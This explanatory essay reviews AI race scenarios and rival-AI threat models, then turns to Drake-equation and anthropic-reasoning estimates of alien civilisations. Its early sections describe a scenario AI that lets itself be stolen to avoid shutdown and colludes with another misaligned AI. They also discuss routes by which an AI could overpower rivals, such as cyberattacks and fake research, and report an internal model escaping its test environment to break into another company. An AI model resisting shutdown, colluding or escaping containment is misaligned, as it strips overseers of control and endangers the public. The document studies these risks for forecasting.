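AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by Steven Veld with help from Lifland and Kokotajlo, describes a closer race in which two other American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain. One of them builds an aligned AI called Elara-3. OpenBrain's Agent-4 is misaligned and expects people to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. It then forms an alliance with China's misaligned AI, later called Deep-2. The alliance holds because neither AI has any hope against the United States without the other.

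Agent-4 later spreads to more than a dozen countries and gains access to their weapons. The two misaligned AIs still put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent, so they negotiate with Elara-3. Deep-2 gets half of space and Agent-4 gets a quarter. Elara-3 gets the remaining quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies, who also keep Earth.

| Ending | Parties to the deal | Division of space | Situation afterwards |
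|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | Two misaligned AIs | Unspecified | One merged AI |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | One aligned AI, one misaligned | Most to the aligned AI | Two parties, one enforcer |
| Veld's scenario | One aligned AI, two misaligned | 25 percent to the aligned AI, 75 percent to the others | Three parties, one enforcer |

The parties merge completely only in the race ending. In the other two, Consensus-1 enforces a division between parties that keep their own goals. That world could still fit Bostrom's definition of a singleton, because nobody can successfully challenge the enforcer. The race ending is also the only one in which people have lost control everywhere, so the other two are weaker guides to how misaligned AIs would treat each other once humans no longer had any control.

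The weaker side does surprisingly well in Veld's deal. He explains that Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and would rather accept a small share than risk losing everything. But if a war carried a 10 percent chance of AI takeover and otherwise left the American side with all of space, that side should accept a quarter only if it valued that quarter at more than 90 percent of the whole. This comparison leaves out the damage from the war itself.

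Enforcement is also much more disruptive than in *AI 2027*. The AIs need nearly a year to make enough of the new chips. For the first few months, inspectors have to keep about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power shut down and cut the high-speed cables between many of the remaining chips. Intelligence agencies must also keep hidden computing power below 5 percent of the total. Even at the end, the AIs are not entirely sure that they have given Consensus-1 the right goals.

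Veld considers it plausible that the deal would collapse and lead to world war. He chose the version where it holds largely because it was easier to model. He also tried endings without Consensus-1 or with a different treaty, but ran into problems with both. He was surprised by how closely his ending resembled the slowdown ending. But he had borrowed Consensus-1 from that ending, so the resemblance is weak evidence that real AIs would choose the same solution.

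Kokotajlo found Veld's sequence of events a little too fast and too optimistic, though he took it seriously because similar things often happen in the team's tabletop exercises. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or a third world war might have broken out.

### What the authors think now

The authors have moved their expected dates in both directions. When they published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for superhuman AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. It also found that China did not seem to have merged its AI projects, which the scenario had predicted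 for mid-2026, but that DeepCent's six-month lag still looked about right.

The assumption that one American company would dominate has held up less well. Lifland told AXRP in August 2026 that the team had assumed this because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when they started writing in early 2024. By the time they published, the race looked closer, but changing the story would have taken too much work. He now thinks a close race is more likely, which could produce AIs with more varied goals, some aligned and some not.

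Asked about a world with three leading companies, Lifland said that if all the companies' AIs were misaligned, the AIs could "probably" cooperate, but that this was unclear and depended on how similar their goals were. He also suspected that a close race might not stay close. A government that favoured one company could help it crush the others, and a company with slightly better AIs would get more value from each chip, so it might be able to buy chips from its competitors.

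## The case for lasting rivalry, and how far ahead the leading AI is

Lifland suspected that a close race between AI companies might not stay close. The AI researcher Beren Millidge reached the opposite conclusion in a January 2026 essay on his blog. He argues that if several projects build powerful AI within months of one another, probably none will have time to dominate the rest, and a small group of rival AIs could then last indefinitely. He considers the evidence for this weak and circumstantial, and calls confident predictions on the subject "foolhardy".

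### Whether self-improvement widens a lead

Millidge thinks that whether self-improvement widens a lead depends on how much faster an AI improves as it becomes more capable. If its rate of improvement rises in proportion to its ability, its ability grows exponentially. If the rate rises less than proportionally, rivals on the same path gradually catch up.

Suppose two AIs follow the same path of improvement three months apart, and the leader is four times as capable as the follower when the follower starts. If each AI's rate of improvement is proportional to its ability, the leader is still four times as capable a year later. If the rate is instead proportional to the square root of ability, the leader's ability after t months might be (1 + t/3)² times its starting level. After 15 months, the leader would be at 36 times that level and the follower at 25 times, so the leader's advantage would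 have shrunk from a factor of 4 to 1.44.

Millidge suspects that returns are less than proportional. Developers must multiply their training resources to get each further fixed reduction in a model's prediction error. Training methods have also improved at a fairly steady yearly rate while the field grew rapidly, so each researcher seems to add less than before. Computer chips are a counterexample. They improved exponentially for decades although, as far as Millidge knows, investment in them did not grow exponentially throughout.

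A leader also needs time for several rounds of improvement. Yudkowsky's early arguments assumed that an AI could think at about the speed of a computer processor and double its ability in seconds or hours. Today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens (short pieces of text) per second, and training a successor commonly takes three to six months. A project six months ahead would finish only one or two rounds before the next project began. More chips and electricity also take months or years to arrive, no matter how intelligent the AI ordering them is.

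These limits apply mainly to an AI that improves by training new models, as companies do now. An AI might instead learn new skills while it works, or rewrite the software around it, such as its tools and memory. Millidge accepts that these methods could be much faster but is unsure how much they could improve an AI, since attempts to teach people to think better have mostly disappointed.

### How the first AI could stop the others

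Even an AI far ahead in intelligence must turn that advantage into power before its rivals catch up. Millidge considers several ways it might do this.

| Route | Time needed | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on rival developers | Probably the shortest, but he gives no figure | Defence generally has the advantage, and defenders would have AI too |
| Weapons used against rivals' staff | Weeks to months | Rivals' own AIs might help them defend or recover |
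| False information and fake research results | Plausibly short enough for a close race | Unknown, since he has little evidence on how well defences would work |
| Political power | Probably years, because elections are years apart | Rivals catch up first |
| Economic power | Probably longer than months | Rivals sell similar AI services |

A close race clearly rules out only the political and economic routes to dominance. Millidge suspects that a fully self-improved superintelligence would be very good at cyberattack. If so, even a lead of weeks might be enough for it to overcome its rivals. His case for several AIs therefore depends heavily on no AI reaching that level before its rivals have good defences.

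Millidge points out that better defences have a drawback if some AIs are aligned, because measures that protect people from a misaligned AI also protect misaligned AIs from an aligned one. He adds that anyone who expects dominance by a single AI to be bad for humanity has a reason to race even with no hope of winning, because finishing a close second leaves the winner less time to dominate.

### Coalitions against the leader

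An AI that cannot win quickly might still win slowly, because more resources let it grow faster, and growth brings it more resources. Large human organisations eventually suffer from poor communication and staff who pursue their own interests. Millidge expects AIs to suffer much less from these problems, so their growth could continue for longer.

He thinks coalitions would usually stop the leader. His main evidence is multiplayer strategy games, where players combine against whoever is pulling ahead. After many rounds of diplomacy, the players tend to settle into two alliances of similar strength. He sees the same pattern in Europe in the 17th and 18th centuries, when groups of states fought to contain whichever state was strongest.

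If strength adds up, a leader that is r times as strong as each of n rivals can beat all of them together only if r is greater than n. A leader twice as strong as each of three rivals would lose to the three combined but could beat any one of them. It might attack them one at a time or offer one of them a deal to leave the coalition. The state of Qin did roughly this in ancient China. It had conquered its six main rivals by 221 BC, although they had repeatedly formed alliances against it.

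The rivals might also agree to share the universe in proportion to their power on Earth, which Millidge considers an obvious way out of a stalemate. He also describes a scenario in which several AIs survive on Earth but only one expands into space. A leader too weak to destroy its rivals might still be able to stop them launching spacecraft. It would have to keep this up for thousands or perhaps millions of years, until its own colonies were too well established to dislodge. Any alien civilisation would then meet only that AI.

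### How close are the leading companies?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reached the same major result on the same day in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* on 26 October that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. The model had found the proof on 16 October, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. A few hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its own model had found a nearly identical proof, also on 16 October, according to Geekweek Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę*.

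The coincidence shocked Russell Impagliazzo, one of the computer scientists who first proposed the hypothesis. The timing suggests that the two companies' models had similar mathematical ability, although one of them might have been able to solve the problem weeks before anyone asked it to.

Broader tests also show a close race. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead that index. Neither did Epoch AI's own work to the standard it expects of an employee. The gap may have been wider earlier in the year. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI's new model in June fell short of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had announced in April, even though OpenAI's model scored 92 percent on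 one coding test and Mythos scored 88. If he was right, OpenAI was then more than two months behind.

Most of these comparisons cover only announced models. Anthropic credits an unreleased research version of Claude with a new result on the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that in November an internal Claude model produced a computer-checked proof of Valiant's conjecture, a 1979 problem about the limits of efficient calculation. OpenAI also has an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2 on the company's main measure of training progress, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that other companies' figures for that measure are not available, so outsiders cannot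 tell whose hidden models are best.

One company could therefore be months ahead without anyone else knowing. The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis are some evidence against such a lead, because both came from internal models, but they cover only one kind of problem in one month.

The lag between two escaped AIs could also be longer than the lag between two companies. If one company's AI escaped and people noticed, the other company might tighten its security or shut its own AI down, which would give the first AI more time without a rival.

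### How far behind is China?

Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models have consistently been months behind American ones on general tests of ability. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, puts the lag at about 6.5 months. Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that the institute also estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China.

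The institute calculated that such a difference in computing power would normally produce a lag of about 13 months. It attributes the shorter actual lag to distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a better one. Distillation helps followers only while the leader lets outsiders use its best model. An escaped AI, or a company that kept its best model secret, could cut off this help, and the lag might then grow towards 13 months.

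The hardware gap should last longer than the gap between models. One of China's largest AI data centres, run by Huawei in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported in Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The Huawei site has the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 by early 2028. But Colossus 2 is growing too, and Epoch AI does not expect the gap to close this decade.

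China also has trouble making enough chips. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need, as Huawei. Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory should grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. The overall gap in computing power, which is the product of the two ratios, would therefore fall only from about 200-fold to about 100-fold.

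China's total computing power is much closer to America's than this suggests because Chinese companies also buy foreign chips and rent access to others through the cloud. American designs will account for about 65 percent of the AI computing power available to China in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. China would lose some of that computing power if the United States blocked its access to foreign cloud services.

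Under Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's formula, if each side's chance of winning a conflict is proportional to its computing power, an AI with 16 times as much as its rival has a 94 percent chance of winning. This is a reason to expect an American AI to prevail over a Chinese one, but two American AIs with similar computing power would have roughly even odds.

Many of China's best models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Heffernan notes that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model soon after launching it in July 2026. American and British testers found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest American models at cyber tasks. Even so, an AI trying to prevent rivals by stopping all later projects would have to deal with everyone able to build on such a model, as well as a handful of companies.

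The American lead may also shrink if companies use it to slow down. Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that if democracies slow AI development by more than their lead, China will overtake them. A company with a 6.5-month lead that paused for five months to make its AI safe would be 1.5 months ahead when it resumed.

### Is progress speeding up?

In November 2026, OpenAI published the clearest evidence of an acceleration, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During pretraining, the main stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. OpenAI reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen to about 0.76. On the usual scale, a loss of 0.99 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were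 choosing between 2.7 equally likely options, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 2.1 options.

Nearly all of the fall in pretraining loss after GPT-4 came in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

This does not mean that AI ability is growing seven times faster. Models improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025 while OpenAI's loss barely changed, because developers taught them to reason at length after pretraining. Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts this.

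A small fall in loss can still greatly change what a model can do. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year before one with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. If other abilities appear as suddenly, a company whose model has a slightly lower loss could briefly have the only AI with those abilities.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, so the acceleration is weak evidence about the returns to self-improvement, on which Millidge's argument depends. But OpenAI also says that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models, and that an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

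Another measure, from METR, is how long a person would take to do the tasks that AI can complete. This length had been doubling every 7 months, but for recent models it doubled about every 3.5 months, according to *METR Time Horizons*. At the recent rate, a rival 6.5 months behind the leader can complete tasks a little over a quarter as long, compared with about half as long at the old rate.

Faster progress on tests may overstate what has changed in practice. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures. On the fourth, models had only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such trends with data on the work OpenAI's staff give to AI. In that data, the length of task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly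 from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict.

### Can AI invent better ways to train AI?

Direct tests of AI's ability to do AI research have so far given Millidge some support. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, even though the experiments cost thousands of dollars.

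METR tested six earlier models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR allowed each AI up to $10,000 per run, and the best two made training about 1 and 1.5 percent faster, as The Decoder reported in *METR introduces a new metric*. METR roughly estimates that human work costs $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement, so people might have achieved about 4 percent with the same budget.

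Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that METR also concluded in June that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. None of these tests covers the internal models that have since solved famous problems in mathematics. Research on AI training depends more on slow and costly experiments than mathematics does, but OpenAI points out that researchers in the field have missed simple ideas for years. A model good at finding such ideas could quickly make these test results out of date.

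### Cyberattack, the fastest route

If an AI has only a short lead, the most likely way for it to stop its rivals is to attack their computers. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI judged Claude Mythos to be about seven months ahead of trend in turning software flaws into working break-ins. It was less clear that the model had become much better at finding flaws.

A seven-month jump is slightly larger than the estimated lag between American and Chinese models. A rival that stayed on trend would therefore have been more than half a year behind in this skill, even if it was close in everything else. The lag in cyber ability could be the one that matters in the timing model, and it can differ a lot from the lag on general tests.

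Better tools for finding flaws help defenders, who can fix what they find, but better tools for exploiting flaws mostly help attackers. If AI improves faster at exploiting flaws than at finding them, attacks will take less time, and developers will have to fix known flaws sooner to stay safe.

Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #179 Part 1* that an internal OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The incident came to light in July 2026, and OpenAI had taken a week to notice it. Permanently disabling a rival AI would be harder than such a break-in, because the rival might have hidden or offline copies.

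### How sudden would an acceleration have to be?

At the current pace, rivals trail the leader closely enough to suggest that there would be several competing AIs rather than a single dominant one. Two American companies are close together, and a leader would have time for at most one or two rounds of training before a Chinese rival caught up. China's hardware disadvantage makes a Chinese AI less likely to be among the survivors, but it does not help one American AI defeat another. The main reasons to think a single AI might dominate are the jump in cyber ability and the possibility that some company has a large hidden lead.

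Without a successful surprise attack, a single winner would probably need much faster progress. Christiano reasons that a project that spent 100 billion dollars would have to become about 100 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. If we use ability as a rough measure of productivity and assume that the leader's head start in time stays fixed, a leader two months ahead would need to double its ability about every nine days to gain a 100-fold advantage. A leader 6.5 months ahead would need to double it about once a month.

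METR's measure of task length doubles every 3.5 months. If it grew seven times faster, matching the acceleration in pretraining loss, it would double about every 15 days. That would be fast enough to give an American AI a 100-fold advantage over a Chinese one 6.5 months behind, but only about a 16-fold advantage over an American rival two months behind.

Training times make it especially hard for an AI to double its capability every nine days. With a new model every three months, capability could double every month if each model were eight times as capable as the last. Doubling every nine days would require each model to be about 1,000 times as capable as the last, or the AI to improve between training runs. An AI that could learn quickly on the job would therefore weaken Millidge's case much more than another fall in pretraining loss would.

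## Two estimates of whether we are alone: Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, and Finnveden

Whichever AI or group of AIs ended up in control of the Earth might one day meet an alien civilisation, if any exist within reach. Astronomers have seen no sign of one. This is called the Fermi observation, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues in 1950 where the aliens were. Two estimates start from this observation and from similar uncertainty about how life begins, but reach opposite conclusions. The first implies that an AI expanding from Earth would probably find space empty, while the second implies that other civilisations would already hold most of the galaxies by the time it arrived.

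### The Drake equation and the trouble with averages

The usual starting point is the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised to estimate N, the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that we could detect:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R* is the number of stars that form in the galaxy each year, fp is the fraction of stars with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. A fraction fl of these planets develop life, a fraction fi of those develop intelligence, and a fraction fc of those produce a civilisation we could detect. L is the number of years such a civilisation stays detectable.

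Suppose ten stars form each year, all have planets, and the average star has half a habitable planet. If fl, fi and fc are each one in ten and L is 10,000 years, N is 50. If life instead starts on only one habitable planet in a billion, N drops to one in two million.

Most people who use the equation enter a single best guess for each factor. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) show that this can mislead badly even when every guess is a fair average. In their example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star produces a civilisation, and each could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The average of each is 0.1, so the product of the averages is one in a billion. With that chance per star, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would contain about 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it contained none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

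But in the example, nobody knows that the factors equal 0.1. When Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21 percent of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny. The average number of civilisations is still 100, because a few very high products pull it up, but the median is only about nine.

Alexander's *SSC Journal Club*, a blog post about the paper, gives a simpler example. If God flips a coin and makes ten billion civilisations on heads and none on tails, the average number of civilisations is five billion. Someone who sees none should conclude that the coin landed tails, and has no paradox to explain.

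### Putting ranges in place of guesses

Sandberg and colleagues applied this to the real equation in two ways. They first collected published guesses for each factor and combined them at random. The resulting values of N had a median of 100, but 30 percent were below one, which they take to mean that we are alone in the galaxy. In 10 percent of cases, N was so low that we would be alone in the observable universe.

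They then chose their own ranges. Most were fairly ordinary, such as 1 to 100 new stars a year and 100 to 10 billion years for L. For the origin of life, however, they assumed a median of one origin per habitable planet over its lifetime, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, so a rate 10⁵⁰ times lower would not be very surprising. One reason for such a wide range is that nobody knows where life can start. If it can start only in a thin film with the right ingredients, rather than throughout the ocean, the available volume could be smaller by a factor of 10¹⁰ or more. Another reason is that the time needed to find a working molecule by chance grows exponentially with the molecule's length.

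With these ranges, they found a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. We can roughly reproduce the second figure by varying only how often life starts and holding every other factor at its middle value. We are then alone in the observable universe if life starts less than once per 30 trillion habitable planets. That rate is 13.5 orders of magnitude below the median, which is only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and a bell curve has 39 percent of its probability below that point.

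These figures do not yet take account of the Fermi observation. Its effect depends on which evidence one counts:

| Evidence | Alone in the Milky Way | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 stars sampled | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using most of a galaxy's starlight, in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
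| No settlers have reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Radio silence from nearby stars is very weak evidence that we are alone, because we could miss most civilisations at that range. The absence of alien settlers is much stronger evidence, since by most estimates settling the whole galaxy would take around ten million years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age.

The Drake equation is better for estimating how many civilisations we might detect than how many an AI might meet. It assumes a steady state and counts civilisations that exist at the same time, but an expanding AI could also meet civilisations that have not arisen yet. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that settlement is hard to fit into the equation. Some civilisations in the observable universe could also be too far away for an AI to meet.

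### Does everything depend on one number?

In a published reply to the paper, a critic objects that the spread of 50 orders of magnitude drives the result and has little justification. When the critic gave fl the same kind of range as the other factors, based on published guesses, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe fell to 0.004 percent. The critic prefers a range in which life starts on 1 to 100 percent of habitable planets, which leaves a 6 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and practically none that we are alone in the observable universe.

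The critic is right that the result depends heavily on the spread. In the rough check above, reducing the spread from 50 orders of magnitude to 10 lowers the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 39 percent to about 9 percent. The critic also points out that, because fl cannot exceed one but has no lower limit, even discovering a new way for life to start could widen the range and so make life seem rarer.

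The case for the critic's own range is weaker. It relies on a 2002 calculation by Lineweaver and Davis, who argued with 95 percent confidence that life arises on at least 13 percent of Earth-like planets, because it started early on Earth. Before considering this evidence, they assumed that every value of the fraction between 0 and 1 was equally likely, which implies only a 0.1 percent chance that life starts on fewer than one planet in a thousand. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, called this assumption "overconfident and unrealistic".

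Life's early start on Earth is only weak evidence that life starts easily. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, restate a formula from Brewer's earlier paper that can be used to measure how weak. If life on Earth was a fluke, it was equally likely to have begun at any point in the planet's 4.5 billion years. An origin after half a billion years is then at most 3.3 times as likely if life starts easily as if it almost never does. Someone who began with even odds would end up at most 77 percent confident that life starts easily, which is far from enough to rule out a nearly empty universe.

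Other starting assumptions make it even more likely that we are alone. In *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, Lacki (2016) spreads probability over a wider range of possibilities and finds only a 15 percent chance that life has arisen on any other planet in the universe. The 38 percent figure is therefore best read as a judgement about how little anyone knows about the origin of life.

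### What to conclude from our own existence

Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, we can infer from life having started on Earth. The more easily life starts, the more likely it was to start here. But in a large enough universe, somebody would exist even if life rarely starts, and they would find that it had started on their planet.

In a hypothetical example, a sparse universe with one civilisation like ours and a crowded universe with 1,000 have equal prior odds.

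Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we should reason as if we were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist, within some reference class such as all civilisations at our stage. Both universes contain at least one such civilisation, so the odds stay even. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we should reason as if we were drawn at random from all observers who might exist. Of the 1,001 possible civilisations, 1,000 are in the crowded universe, so its probability rises to 99.9 percent.

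Evidential decision theory, a view about how to make choices, can lead to similar behaviour without changing the probabilities. An evidential decision theorist chooses the act that they would be most glad to learn they had chosen. If civilisations just like ours reason as we do, our choosing something is evidence that they have chosen it too. In the crowded universe, each of our choices is then matched by 999 others.

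Suppose each civilisation can prepare for meeting others. A civilisation that prepares gains 1 in the crowded universe and loses 10 in the sparse one, where the effort is wasted.

| Approach | Chance of the crowded universe | Expected value of preparing | Prepare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, counting only our own civilisation | 50% | −4.5 | No |
| SIA, counting only our own civilisation | 99.9% | +0.99 | Yes |
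| SSA with evidential decision theory, adding up the results for all civilisations | 50% | +495 | Yes |

Someone who combined SIA with evidential decision theory would count the factor of 1,000 twice and act as if the odds were a million to one.

The best-known objection to SIA is Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to test whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. The philosopher tells them the test is unnecessary and offers to bet on the larger number at odds of a trillion trillion to one. Brewer and colleagues give a similar example, in which a woman who has spent her life in a prison cell uses a rule much like SIA. She becomes 99.9 percent sure, from her own existence alone, that life starts on more than one in a thousand suitable sites.

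They propose a rule under which our existence counts only against hypotheses that make it unlikely for *anyone* to exist anywhere. Under this rule, an almost empty universe remains quite possible, as in Sandberg and colleagues' estimate.

SSA also has a strange consequence, known as the doomsday argument. If we are a random draw from all the humans who will ever live, our place in the birth order is more likely if the total is small, which is a reason to expect humanity to end sooner. SIA cancels this effect. Brewer and colleagues' rule keeps it, which they accept as a mild result. Since both sides have odd conclusions, pointing to the other's is not enough to settle the dispute.

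### Finnveden's model

In 2019 the researcher Lukas Finnveden worked out how Sandberg and colleagues' estimate changes if we treat our existence as evidence that civilisations are common. He estimated f, the fraction of Earth-like planets that eventually produce a civilisation that spreads between galaxies. This fraction is the product of fl, fi and a new factor, fs, the fraction of civilisations that send probes to other galaxies.

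He took fi from Sandberg and colleagues and let fs range from 0.0001 to 1. For the origin of life, he kept their spread of 50 orders of magnitude but lowered the median from one origin per planet to one per 10¹⁰⁰ planets. He started with life this rare to show that it would end up fairly common anyway.

The Fermi observation then sets an upper limit on f. Finnveden assumed that probes travel at 80 percent of the speed of light and stop to regain speed every 300 million years. He also assumed that a civilisation typically takes about 4.55 billion years to appear on a new planet, as ours did. By now, probes could have reached us from about 1.74 × 10¹⁶ Earth-like planets. If we call this number M, the chance that none of those planets sent any is

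(1 − f)^M ≈ e^(−fM)

If f were 10⁻¹⁵, that chance would be about 3 in 100 million, so f is almost certainly lower. If f were 10⁻²⁰, the chance would be above 99.9 percent. The Fermi observation is therefore strong evidence against high values of f but almost no evidence against low ones. Without SIA, most of the remaining probability is on values so low that we are alone.

SIA pulls the other way. The number of civilisations that get as far as ours is proportional to fl × fi, so Finnveden multiplied the probability of each combination of values by that product. He left out fs because it concerns what civilisations do after reaching our stage. Within the range that matters, his prior gives each order of magnitude about the same probability, so the result depends almost entirely on

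f × e^(−fM)

This is largest when fM equals one, meaning that on average one civilisation would have reached us by now. Finnveden's median for f is 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷, or about one planet in 26 quadrillion. At that value, a galaxy like ours had roughly an even chance of still being empty. Raising the starting median for the origin of life back to one per planet changes the median for f only to 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁷.

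*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) reaches the same formula with a simpler model, which leaves out the "hard steps" in evolution that Hanson's model of fast-expanding civilisations assumes. The model gives every galaxy a small, constant chance of launching probes that copy themselves, spread in all directions and stop new observers from arising. If probes travel at nearly the speed of light, half the universe would be full today even if only one galaxy in a billion had ever launched any. At a tenth of that speed, it would take one galaxy in a million. SIA gives the most weight to a universe that is 63 percent full, which is again the point where an average of one wave of probes would have reached any given place.

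### Who gets there first

Finnveden next simulated the spread of civilisations through a sphere containing some 400 billion galaxies, which he represented by about 100,000 points. Civilisations appear at random at a rate set by f and the number of planets of the right age. Each one expands at 80 percent of the speed of light and keeps every galaxy it reaches first. The simulation runs until about 60 billion years after the Big Bang, when hardly any new planets are forming.

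He compared when other civilisations would reach each galaxy with when probes from Earth would, if they left now. In expectation, other civilisations will have colonised 95 percent of the reachable universe by the time Earth's probes arrive. In his summary, others would eventually reach about 70 percent of the remainder, and the other 30 percent would have stayed empty without us. In his detailed results, the split is 64 and 36 percent.

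Earth's probes arrive first at an average of 5 percent of the galaxies they can reach, but at only 0.5 percent if f takes its median value. The average is higher because the probes do much better if f is low. At 80 percent of the speed of light, probes could reach about half of the affectable universe's 20 billion galaxies, so even 0.5 percent would be around 50 million galaxies, and 5 percent would be around 500 million.

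The speed of probes has little effect on the shares, as long as probes can maintain it. If probes were ten times slower, only a thousandth as many planets could have sent probes to us by now, so f could be a thousand times higher without contradicting the Fermi observation. Earth's probes could also reach only a thousandth as many galaxies, which cancels the effect of the higher f.

Timing matters more: if habitable planets formed early and civilisations develop quickly, others would eventually reach 49 percent of the space that Earth's probes get to first, compared with 81 percent if planets formed late and civilisations develop slowly. Finnveden told a reader that he had little confidence in his exact distribution for f, but thought the true share was probably between 30 and 95 percent.

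A bigger uncertainty is whether travel between galaxies is possible. If it is impossible, civilisations can be very common without any having reached us, so SIA strongly favours its being impossible. If that has a prior probability of 1 percent and would allow a million times as many civilisations like ours, SIA makes it about 10,000 times as likely as the alternative. Grace has similarly argued that SIA predicts we will never leave the solar system.

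Finnveden excluded such cases because civilisations that cannot expand have little influence on the distant future. This is reasonable for someone deciding what to work on, but it makes his 95 percent estimate conditional on expansion being possible. Someone who accepts SIA might be nearly certain that an *expanding* AI would meet others, and still doubt that any AI will expand that far.

### Acting as if SIA were true

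Finnveden prefers anthropic decision theory to treating SIA as a rule about what to believe. Armstrong (2011) developed the theory in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* to settle what to do in such cases without first settling the probabilities. Like evidential decision theory, it takes into account that identical agents will make identical choices. An agent who follows it can consider the sparse and crowded universes equally likely and still act as if the crowded one were 1,000 times as likely.

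This works only for agents who care about what happens in other civilisations and add up the good and bad across all of them, as total utilitarians do. If an agent cares about the average outcome instead, a gain of 1 to each of 1,000 civilisations still counts as 1, so in the earlier example preparing is worth −4.5 and the agent should refuse. But if the average also covers a huge population elsewhere that the choice does not affect, a gain to 1,000 civilisations raises the average about 1,000 times as much as a gain to one, and the agent again acts as if SIA were true.

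How selfish agents bet depends on whom they regard as themselves. According to Armstrong, an agent who cares only about one particular body bets as if SIA were true, while one who would care about whichever copy happened to exist bets as if SSA were true. Values that level off once enough is at stake do not fit Finnveden's argument either, because the thousandth civilisation might then add almost no value.

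In a comment on Finnveden's model, Armstrong described a case where SIA and his own theory give different answers even for total utilitarians. On one hypothesis, all planets almost exactly like Earth are inhabited and no others are. On the other, every planet has a 50 percent chance of being inhabited. Suppose 1,000 of a million planets are near-copies of Earth. The first hypothesis gives 1,000 civilisations in our exact position and the second gives 500, so SIA favours the first by two to one.

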